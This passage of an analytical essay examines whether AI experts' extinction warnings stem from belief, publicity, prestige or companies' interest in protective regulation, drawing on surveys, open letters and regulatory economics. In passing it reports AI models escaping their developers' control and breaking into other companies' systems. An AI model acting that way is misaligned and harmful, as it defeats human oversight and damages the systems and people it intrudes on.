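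A critic could reply that people are rewarded for believing in AGI, and that may be true. But the believers in the London survey were also significantly more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, so the same expectation seems to make some people frightened and others impatient. A motive for exaggerating AI's power could therefore explain why people expect a great deal from it, but not why only some of them are afraid.

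### What a signature means

Newspapers report public letters more often than surveys, and readers tend to assume that everyone who signs is convinced. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce existential risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 50,000 people signed it in under two months. In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) examined why the early signatories had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and interviewed 21 signatories.

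Almost none of these signatories had much hope of getting a pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs AI research at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

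They had all signed because they thought companies were developing AI too fast. Some blamed competition more than the developers themselves, and hoped the letter would give, in the words of the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, "some cover to companies for being cautious". Others wanted governments to act. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that any signatory really expected a pause, but thought that nothing else would have attracted so much attention from the press and regulators. The dangers they described included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, environmental damage and the concentration of power in a few companies. Several of these were also common worries in the London survey a year later.

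Struckman and Kupiec admit their sample was small and biased. Three quarters of the people they wrote to did not contribute, and they sought out extra signatories from MIT. People with reservations about the letter may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The interviews took place in spring 2023, and some of these signatories may have become more worried since. But even this small sample shows that counting signatures can greatly overstate how many people expect a catastrophe.

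The second famous letter of 2023 was harder to sign for reasons other than extinction, because it was one sentence long and did not mention concerns such as misinformation. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But the letter did not say how likely extinction was. A signatory could have thought the chance was one in a thousand and still wanted governments to work on reducing it, just as people support defences against asteroids.

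The 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published that July, all worked for frontier AI companies. They wrote that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that there was a "real risk" of AI improving faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

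The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Anthropic's early recruitment from the AI safety community cannot explain all of these signatures, because twelve of the twenty people at the top of the list came from OpenAI and its foundation, Google, Meta and Thinking Machines. The other eight worked at Anthropic.

By the time of ACS's *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data*, more than 1,250 people had signed. They wanted to make it possible to slow AI development later, but ACS described them as begging the government to slow it down. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi collected explanations from signatories. Dean Ball said that most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

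Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, was far more alarmed than the July letter he signed suggested. He put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at around 40%, but warned that the number was very approximate and changed from day to day. Other signers may have been more alarmed too. Letters can also overstate concern, since most of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were calmer than the pause letter suggested.

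A list of signatories also doesn't show how many people could have signed. Many of the signatories' colleagues did not sign, and they may have disagreed, feared their managers, or never seen the letter. Because so many senior people signed, refusing might even have been the more awkward choice at some companies.

### People who left, and officials

Former employees have given some of the most dramatic warnings. Alexander writes that Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on alignment. Two days after Coxon's resignation, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk"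 of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Alexander's examples show that some people still warn about AI risk after they no longer have the job or the salary. They can't show that former staff are as worried as current staff, because people who leave an AI company without any worries rarely say so publicly. To compare the groups properly, someone would have to survey everyone who left in a given year, including those who moved to unrelated work.

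Warnings from different groups are also not always independent evidence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) credited Coxon's thread with prompting others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to speak out. Later that month, Olson's *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself* (2026) reported that pioneers of the field and company executives were warning of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable. People who speak to the press one after another may have formed their views independently, but the timing is not evidence that they did.

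The same caution applies to politicians. After the July letter, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand that they pause development. He cited recent cases of AI models escaping their developers' control, a comment by Bengio and the employees' letter. Anyone who had already counted the employees and Bengio would learn little more about the size of the risk by also counting Sanders.

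Concern among national security professionals is more surprising, since many have spent their careers trying to keep their country ahead of its rivals. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of those it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. The 111 respondents included former US under secretaries and retired generals or admirals (Mauro, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

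The sample of 111 is small, and the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, supported the survey. The result also depends on how much risk each person would accept. An officer who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and would tolerate no more than that, counts towards the majority but would not be among the AI Impacts respondents who gave 10% or more.

### What anonymity rules out

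Over half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave extinction a probability of at least 10%, although the survey reports only totals and so brings them no personal publicity. If researchers talked about extinction mainly to get attention, most of them should have given low figures when their names were not attached. A wish for publicity is therefore a poor explanation of concern among ordinary researchers, although it may still explain why particular people give interviews.

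Anonymity does less to stop people from answering strategically to help a cause. The first AI Impacts survey was the 16th most discussed scientific paper in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts. A researcher who wanted more safety funding or stricter laws could guess that a high number would help produce a useful headline. But one answer in 1,580 barely changes the result, and researchers who wanted less regulation could give low numbers for the same reason.

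Anonymous respondents can still hold motivated beliefs. They also read many of the same papers and news stories, so their 1,580 answers are much weaker evidence than 1,580 independent investigations would be.

Even an anonymous survey can be skewed by who chooses to reply. Only about 5% of the people the London team emailed completed its survey, and the team assumes that those interested in its questions were more likely to do so. Self-selection was extreme at a public Harvard University event about existential risk from AI, where the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey before the event began. Their mean estimate of the risk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in the original survey. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later, but people who attend an evening event about extinction are not a random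 sample.

Suppose, as an illustration of self-selection in a survey, that 35% of AI researchers would put the risk at 10% or more, and that they are twice as likely to reply as everyone else. They would then make up 70 of every 135 replies, or 52%, so the survey would suggest that most researchers are concerned when only about a third are. But if only 10% of researchers were concerned, they would have to be almost ten times as likely to reply as the others to make up 52% of replies. Self-selection could plausibly turn a large minority into a majority, but it is much less likely to account for all of the reported concern.

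Some experts may understate their fears when they aren't anonymous. In the thread announcing his resignation, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and that he heard the same people express fear in private. He was describing what other people said, so the claim rests on his word alone. A commenter on an older poll, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, similarly guessed that putting names to answers had selected for lower estimates. If this is generally true, a wish for a good reputation makes experts sound calmer than they are, the opposite of what the publicity theory predicts.

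### The pattern by group

The evidence is much better for academics than for anyone else. The evidence on company heads, former staff and retired scientists consists mostly of statements by a few well-known people.

| Group | Evidence of concern | Evidence of less concern | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | Over half of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar, according to Alexander | Only about 3% named existential risk as their main worry to O’Donovan and colleagues | People who reply may differ from those who don't |
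| Company staff | 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* | Researchers in firms of all kinds agreed more often than others that the public worries too much | No count of employees who chose not to sign |
| Company heads | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 extinction statement | LeCun, who runs his own AI company, says he is not worried | Very few people, all with large commercial interests |
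| Former staff | Coxon, Kokotajlo and Christiano have warned of catastrophe | Unknown, since people who leave without worries seldom say so | The best-known leavers are the most alarmed |
| Retired scientists | Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely | Some retired academics were among the pause-letter signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, most of whom foresaw no apocalypse | A few individuals |
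| Officials | A majority of 111 national security professionals put the risk at or above what they would tolerate, according to the Institute for Security and Technology | Sacks, a former White House adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for American distrust of AI | Small sample, and a campaigning organisation supported the survey |

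## Prestige and media attention

Publicity is a poor explanation for the views ordinary researchers give in anonymous surveys, but the public mostly hears from the few who give interviews, sign letters and post under their own names. These people can gain prestige among their peers or attention from the general public. They often gain both, but they can also gain one at the expense of the other.

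The astronomer Carl Sagan became famous on American television. *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically* (Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues, 2008) reports his biographers' conclusion that this fame kept him from getting tenure at Harvard and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Colleagues assumed that anyone so popular could not be doing much real science, although Sagan published about one peer-reviewed paper a month throughout his career. Scientists now call this assumption the Sagan effect. A researcher who warns of human extinction may also become famous while her colleagues think less of her, so a critic who says she is "after status" should say whose opinion she is supposed to care about.

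### Andrew Ng's account

In his 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch, an AI newsletter, Andrew Ng argues that spreading fear of AI is an inexpensive way to get people talking about you or your company, and that it makes you look relevant to later conversations about AI. He adds that it lets people play the saviour. An entrepreneur can say that his competitors' products are dangerous and his own is safe, and a legislator can promise to protect voters from a risk of extinction that her colleagues callously ignore.

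Ng then says he has seen people start with mild remarks about the dangers of AI, get a little attention or praise, and become more alarmist. After a few such steps, he says, they are subject to what psychologists call commitment and consistency bias, which makes people feel obliged to stay in line with what they have already said, so some of them keep going in the same direction.

This account is strong because it doesn't require anyone to lie or even to have a plan. On this account, people form motivated beliefs in small steps, each of which can feel like honest reflection. Expertise may offer little protection, since reporters seek out experts.

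Ng is cautious about guessing at any one person's motives and names nobody. He says he sympathizes with AI developers and open-source software. His account explains the warnings only if they attract attention, researchers want that attention, and getting it changes what they say or believe.

### Whether alarm gets coverage

The best experiment on negative news comes from Upworthy, a website that showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials and found that each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%. This effect is small, since one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which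 are much milder than "extinction".

Existential risks get less news coverage than some other AI risks, which we might not expect if predicting extinction were an unusually easy way into the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risks in only 7.2% of 16,312 articles from around the world, compared with 50.6% for societal risks such as job losses and political deception. A language model sorted the articles and made a fair number of mistakes, but probably too few to account for the difference. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found failures of AI safety in 20% of American articles about AI's harms, but this category was very broad. In right-leaning outlets it covered stories about the annihilation of humankind, while left-leaning outlets were more likely to complain that ChatGPT's safeguards broke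 easily.

These percentages don't show how much attention each speaker got. If very few researchers talk about extinction and one article in fourteen still mentions it, each of those researchers may be getting a lot of attention.

Frightening claims became easier to get into the news after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared the six months before the release with the six months after on 18 popular English-language news sites. The number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, and warning language became about three times as common. In a sample of sentences about danger, the share in which AI was the source of the danger rose from about a third to two thirds. Much of this increase came from worries about fraud and cheating, but vague threats from AI also roughly doubled as a share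 of the sample. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), the extinction statement of 2023 attracted more public and media attention than any other effort to communicate the risk.

Optimists also get media coverage. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews research showing that AI news is mostly positive and follows the industry's lead. In a 2018 British study, nearly 60% of articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. Most of this research predates ChatGPT, but it suggests that a researcher who wanted media attention could also have got it by making optimistic claims about AI, such as that it would cure cancer.

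Even among alarming claims about AI, extinction has not always been the best topic for attracting a large audience. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, published an essay warning that AI would upend office work. It drew more than 55 million views in a day (Kahn, 2026, *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*). Sharma's resignation post that same month, which warned that "the world is in peril", reached a small fraction of that audience.

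### Whether scientists want publicity

Many scientists hope to benefit from publicity. *Perceived behavioral control as a moderator* cites studies in which they expected public appearances to improve their reputations and raise the profile of their research centres. They may be right. According to *Bridging the Divide between Science and Journalism*, papers in a leading medical journal get about 73% more citations if the *New York Times* reports them. A strike at the newspaper in the late 1970s let researchers test whether this was only because it picked more important papers. *Public engagement is key for the future of science research* reports that papers the *Times* would have covered but for the strike received fewer citations than those it did cover. Publicity therefore seems to have helped, at least for medical findings, but colleagues may not reward a prediction of catastrophe in the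 same way.

Scientists' appetite for publicity also varies widely. Jensen and his colleagues studied thousands of scientists at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, between 2004 and 2006. About half did no public outreach, such as talks or interviews, in those three years, while the most active 5% did half of it. Those who took part published slightly more than average, contrary to the Sagan effect, but outreach made almost no difference to their promotion. In *How Academic Biologists and Physicists View Science Outreach*, scientists likewise complained that outreach does little for their careers, especially when they apply for tenure.

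So most scientists are not chasing fame, but the attention theory only has to be true of the small number who appear on television, and they presumably mind attention least. Many of them also had prestige before they got media attention. Ryazanov and his co-authors cite a study of three decades of American and British news in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the space given to AI experts. *Scientists Popularizing Science* found that 73% of the academics who gave TED talks, a popular series of online lectures, were already full professors.

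### What extinction talk did to a reputation

Before 2023, a machine-learning researcher who talked about extinction risked looking foolish to colleagues. David Krueger, who works in the field, described its attitude in *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?*, an essay for *New Scientist* in April 2023. He recalls that before 2012 he knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but assumed that researchers had good reasons for not worrying about them.

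After ten years in the field, Krueger had concluded that the reasons were mainly cultural and historical. Several waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked on narrower problems such as driving. When people outside the field raised the question again, he writes, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction, and were often themselves ignorant of the arguments.

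Krueger is worried about AI risk and is explaining why other researchers are not, so his account is also a debunking argument and deserves the same caution as Ng's. But Ng, who disagrees with him about the risk, supplies some evidence for the stigma. In 2024 he was still describing extinction scenarios as "based less on science than science fiction" and their promoters as fear mongers, which gave young researchers who hoped to impress him a reason to keep quiet about such concerns.

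Voicing concern about AI risk has become less damaging to a researcher's reputation since Krueger wrote. The extinction statement of May 2023 made it safer for worried researchers to speak publicly. Hinton began his warnings that month and won a Nobel Prize the next year. The prize was for his early work on neural networks, so it shows that his warnings had not ruined his standing, but not that they had raised it.

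How much respect a researcher gains by warning about AI risk depends on which colleagues hear the warning. Häggström (2024) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who found when he moved into AI safety in 2022 that the AI safety and AI ethics communities "despise each other". People in AI ethics mostly study harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination, and many regard talk of extinction as a distraction. A researcher who warns of extinction could therefore lose friends in AI ethics while making them in AI safety.

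The date of a warning affects how well prestige and attention explain it. Someone who was already arguing in 2015 that AI might kill everyone risked losing colleagues' respect and had a fairly small audience. By the summer of 2023, someone starting to make that argument had a large audience and much less to fear from colleagues.

### Whether rewards change the message

Ng may well have watched people become more alarmist as they received more attention. But without names and dates, nobody can check whether the attention came first or what else changed in the meantime. AI itself changed enormously, so a person who sounded mildly worried in 2023 and terrified in 2026 might have been responding to the attention, or to models that had begun breaking into other companies' systems.

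Separating these explanations would require comparing how risk estimates changed among researchers who were equally worried at first, only some of whom became famous for their concern. If Ng is right, the famous ones should have become more alarmed than the others. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

Consistency bias better explains why people keep their views than why they first adopted them, and it should affect sceptics as much as believers. Ng too had a public position to defend. A year before his letter on motives, he had argued in another Halloween issue of The Batch that exaggerated fear of extinction was scaring young people away from AI.

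People can also resist the bias. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 extinction statement. Two days after it was published, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) that he should learn not to sign group statements. He still thought catastrophic risk was worth worrying about, but he expected to see new dangers coming long before they arrived. Backing away was fairly easy for him because he had signed a single sentence along with hundreds of other people. It would be much harder for someone who had written a book predicting human extinction and lived off the lecture fees.

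Some rewards encourage people to understate their concern about AI risk. If Coxon is right that senior people tone down their fears in the press, the wish to be taken seriously is stronger for people in those jobs than the temptation to alarm.

### A famous scientist and an unknown employee

People who already have a lot of attention should be less tempted by it. By 2023 Hinton had a Turing Award and, according to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, was the most cited living scientist. Reporters would have wanted his opinion of ChatGPT whatever that opinion was. He had little prestige left to gain and a good deal to lose, since many colleagues still thought of extinction from AI as science fiction.

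Hinton was famous among computer scientists, but few newspaper readers are likely to have known his name before he left Google. He may have enjoyed becoming a public figure, and a taste for publicity might explain why he gives so many interviews. It doesn't explain why he uses them to warn about AI, because he could also have become a public figure by celebrating the technology he had helped to invent. The press regularly quotes LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, saying that the fears are overblown. Hinton's own explanation, as Lichtenberg reports it, is that he had thought general AI was decades away and had revised that estimate down.

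Coxon was unknown, so attention could have changed his life, and it did. Within days he had spoken to Axios, *Wired* and *Time*. Gizmodo reports that he might next write independent commentary on AI or work for an auditing agency, and that he has more choices than he had a week earlier. He gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted anything, so he clearly wanted an audience.

Wanting an audience is weak evidence about Coxon's motive, because someone who thought that his former employers might kill everyone would want one too. The timing of his departure is more informative. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon's stock in Anthropic would have vested two months later. If he had cared only about fame, he could have waited, collected the stock and posted the same thread in November, close to Anthropic's share sale, when reporters would have been at least as interested.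 He might have feared that someone else would speak first, but leaving early still fits urgency better than self-promotion. He still holds stock in OpenAI, but he said he was leaving the field altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

Coxon could not have known that more than 100 million people would see his post. The closest precedents, Sharma's post and Leike's, had drawn far smaller audiences, although Leike was much more senior at OpenAI than Coxon was at Anthropic. Coxon's motive should be judged by the audience he could reasonably expect, and a sensible forecast would have been a few million views and a busy week. Axios writes that the warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it, which Coxon did not control. If fifty people leave AI companies with a warning and one person's post spreads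 widely, the public will remember only that person, who need not have wanted fame any more than the other forty-nine did.

### Sceptics get attention too

A widely reported warning also draws attention to its critics. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* describes a "tsunami of media attention" after the Anthropic employees spoke out. It was published a day after their posts, as a follow-up to an essay he had already contributed to the debate. Kahn's article attacked the assumptions of Shumer's essay, and it reached readers partly because that essay had gone viral. This doesn't mean that Newport or Kahn was insincere, but they had the same opportunity for attention as the people they were criticising, and a reader who suspects one side of enjoying it has the same reason to suspect the other.

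*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) collects arguments that talk of existential risk raises media companies' engagement and revenue because it sounds sensational. Dismissals of the risk can also be sensational, such as a headline calling superintelligence a fairy tale. In *VET* (2026), Morris sorts public talk about AI into hype, doom, denial and normalcy, and warns that exaggerated positions have polarised the discussion. Experts with moderate, uncertain views lose out, because producers are unlikely to invite back a professor who thinks the chance of catastrophe is perhaps 2%, isn't sure that anyone can estimate it, and wants twenty minutes to explain why.

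If attention rewards confidence at both extremes, it can't explain why someone chose one over the other. It might still push people further towards the side they were already on.

### Whom we hear and what they believe

There is strong evidence that attention determines whom the public hears. Leike and Coxon, for example, published similar posts that drew unequal audiences. Before 2023, stigma probably kept some worried researchers quiet, so the public heard less concern than existed. Since then, news outlets have sought out warnings, and a viewer who counts the frightened experts on television may well overestimate how many there are.

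There is much less evidence that attention determines what experts believe. Ng's mechanism is plausible and has probably influenced some people, most likely those who started warning about AI after 2023 and now make a living from it. But his evidence is his recollections of unnamed acquaintances, and Hinton and Coxon both fit the explanation poorly. The claim that experts are lying for attention is even harder to support, since a liar in Coxon's position would have done better to wait for his stock.

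Prestige is harder to dismiss, because it can influence people who never speak to a reporter. Suppose a 24-year-old joins an AI company where, as Marks says, the most senior people are the most worried. She admires them, they decide which projects she works on, and the colleagues who take the risk seriously seem to be the clever ones. She could easily become worried for that reason, and she would say she was worried even on an anonymous questionnaire. If her colleagues also became worried because they wanted their seniors' respect, their agreement would be weak evidence of the risk.

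## Frontier companies' interest in protective rules

An AI company can profit from its employees' fears about AI even when the employees themselves don't. If frightened staff and outside scientists persuade a government to regulate AI, the rules may hurt the company's competitors more than the company itself. Economists have studied this kind of gain for more than fifty years, mostly in older industries such as trucking and air travel.

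### How firms profit from regulation

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and are its main beneficiaries. Many economists had assumed that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, explain that he treated regulation as a product, which businesses buy from politicians with campaign money and jobs. Businesses may want subsidies, fixed prices, limits on substitute products, or control over who can enter the industry. Stigler thought they would usually rather keep newcomers out than take a subsidy, because newcomers could claim a share of the subsidy. Businesses often succeed because one firm may have millions at stake in a rule, while each voter loses too little to make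 the rule worth studying.

A rule that keeps newcomers out is a regulatory moat, and regulatory capture is one way to get it. Most later writers on regulatory capture cite Stigler, although he never used the phrase. Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and did not admit a single new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years. A moat can also appear without capture, if legislators who owe the industry nothing write a rule that small firms can't afford to follow.

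Stigler allowed for exceptions, writing on his opening page that regulation may also be "thrust upon" an industry (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018). Carrigan and Coglianese add that companies often fight costly rules and lose. They also describe a gap in Stigler's evidence that matters for AI. He found that American states set stricter weight limits for trucks where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks competed most with trains. This suggested that the railways had used the law against a rival. But those states may also have been more crowded, and heavy trucks are more dangerous where more people live. Stigler assumed, without showing it, that a rule that helped an industry must be bad for the public.

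### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He found that industry representatives did not always oppose expensive rules, and that some feared he would get rid of them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

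Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* added that the bootleggers care most about a rule's details. They will back a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. The paper also described how efforts to protect the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices rose so much that the company's quarterly profit went up by 81%. Its owners and the environmentalists both welcomed the result.

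Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" model takes the Baptists' beliefs for granted, so it isn't a rival explanation for those beliefs. Weyerhaeuser's profit from logging restrictions is no evidence about whether the owls needed the forest, and it doesn't explain why environmentalists cared about owls. Similarly, a critic can believe both that Anthropic profits from Hinton's warnings and that Hinton means them. The profit would explain only why a proposed rule has powerful supporters.

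The roles of bootlegger and Baptist are harder to separate within the companies. Yandle wrote of bootleggers "in Baptist costumes", who present a financial interest as a moral one, such as the American corn growers who defended their ethanol subsidy in 1998 by pointing to global warming. An Anthropic employee who owns Anthropic stock may also sincerely fear extinction, and so have both motives at once.

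### A rule that costs $10 million

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on testing, paperwork and lawyers. In August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). At that rate, the company would take in $10 million in under an hour and a half. A start-up with $50 million in annual revenue would have to spend a fifth of it to comply.

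Now suppose the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| $2 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |

The start-up no longer has any burden, but the company with $600 million in revenue still pays more than a hundred times the share of revenue that the giant does. A company just under the limit also has a reason to stay there, because growing from $499 million to $501 million would add $2 million in revenue and $10 million in costs.

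Real compliance costs rise somewhat with a company's size, since a company with more models and users has more to test and report. And $10 million is a small obstacle for a frontier competitor, which needs chips and data centres that cost billions. Kahn accepts that large companies find rules easier to meet, but points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food regulations. He quotes a joke by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a sandwich shop there has to follow more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic. But a restaurant is much cheaper to start than a frontier company, so losing competitors may matter more in AI.

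An exemption based on revenue is less useful to developers of open-weight models, who publish the numbers that make up a trained model (its weights) so that anyone can download and run it. A small laboratory would fall below the limit, but Alibaba, which also releases such models, would not. Some rules would be impossible for these developers to follow, however much they spent. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei wrote that it is very hard to monitor how people use open-weight models, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. If a law required developers to watch for dangerous use and switch off a faulty model, a company that keeps its weights private would have to hire more staff, while an open-weight developer would have to stop publishing its models. The law might still be a good one, because a dangerous model is worse if nobody can switch it off.

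### The critics' case

The charge centred on open models from early on. In October 2023 Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source software. The same month LeCun, in a post on X, accused Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of trying to capture regulation of their industry. He told the physicist Max Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving the lobbyists ammunition. LeCun was casting the three company heads as bootleggers and the three scientists as Baptists. He worked at the time for Meta, which gave its models away and would have suffered from rules against doing so.

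Pietsch reported that in 2025 David Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. In August 2026 Sacks said that a federal agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and would leave models waiting for approval while China went ahead. He also wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while he and his allies think it is too powerful to centralise. An exemption for small firms would address the complaint about start-ups but not the one about concentration of power.

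Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, made the case in more detail in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He compared Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process so expensive that makers of generic drugs can't get through it. Only rich companies could pay for independent safety tests, he argued, and a ten-person start-up could not cope with complicated compliance rules. But hardly any start-ups that small train frontier models, and lawmakers can exempt those that don't. Miller is more convincing about open models. If rules drove them off the market, businesses that now run a free model would have to rent one from a company such as Anthropic.

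Some critics suspect that the companies want to stop competing with one another. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that customers can switch chatbots so easily that each company has to keep building a better model just to keep its customers. An agreement to stop competing would relieve this pressure, but antitrust law forbids it, and Chinese open-weight models are only about four months behind. Fear of superintelligence might lead the government to permit the agreement. Dayen (2026), in *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?*, also writes that the companies would benefit financially from slowing down, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

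This theory explains why a company would ask for limits on its own next model, which a wish to keep out newcomers does not. Suppose two companies each spend $20 billion on a new model to win the other's customers. If both finish, neither gains any customers and each is $20 billion poorer. Both would do better if both stopped, but a company that stopped alone would lose customers to the other. So a company's willingness to hold back its own models is weak evidence that it fears AI risk if the same rule holds back its rivals.

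The terms of a slowdown would reveal more about a company's motives. A company frightened of AI should be willing to let outsiders decide when development can speed up again. It would not need an agreement on prices, or protection from cheap Chinese models that are no more dangerous than those already on sale. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, grants that AI is improving and that some dangerous events have happened. His main objection is that the companies are asking to write the rules themselves.

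Doctorow's theory fits some companies better than others. He believes AI companies lose money on every new customer, and that their claims to be profitable depend on unusual accounting. Bloomberg's sources said Anthropic had made a profit in its latest quarter on an "adjusted" basis, the sort of claim he distrusts. But they also said its revenue was running at more than seven times the rate of late 2025, and a company growing that fast has a lot to lose from a slowdown. Doctorow writes that many of OpenAI's best customers moved to Claude almost overnight after a major update. On his theory, OpenAI should therefore have been keener than Anthropic to slow down. Yet Anthropic publicly raised the idea of a slowdown in June 2026, days after filing to go public, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

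### Danger as advertising and as a distraction

Critics called statements like the one in June "doom marketing", which Bloomberg describes as hyping products as so good that they are bad. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls an essay by Amodei about the dangers of AI "a masterpiece of the form". Companies can advertise this way without influencing outside scientists. Doctorow uses "criti-hype" for critics who repeat a company's boasts and add that they are bad news. A professor who warns that AI will soon outthink everyone is praising the product even if he dislikes the company.

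Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei, who had predicted that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs, and Altman both softened their message about jobs as their companies prepared to go public. If alarm sold shares, they should have become more alarming. They may have judged that investors like to hear about powerful AI but not about mass unemployment. Some investors dislike the rest of the message too. Gavin Baker complained on a podcast in August 2026 that Amodei was turning the public against AI and making business harder for the whole industry. His complaint is evidence that the warnings hurt business, though warnings that frighten voters might still impress corporate customers.

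A company might also talk about extinction so that people pay less attention to the harm it is doing now. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, writes that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. A company with this motive would gain even if nobody bought its products or passed a law, as long as reporters and voters paid less attention to the harm.

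Warnings about extinction have not distracted attention from AI's other risks. In the worldwide study of news coverage, societal risks such as job losses appeared far more often than extinction did. American opposition to data centres grew in the same months as the warnings, and Baker thinks the warnings helped it grow. Executives may have hoped for a distraction, but since the warnings have failed so badly at providing one, that hope is a poor explanation of why they continue to issue them.

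### Amodei's reply

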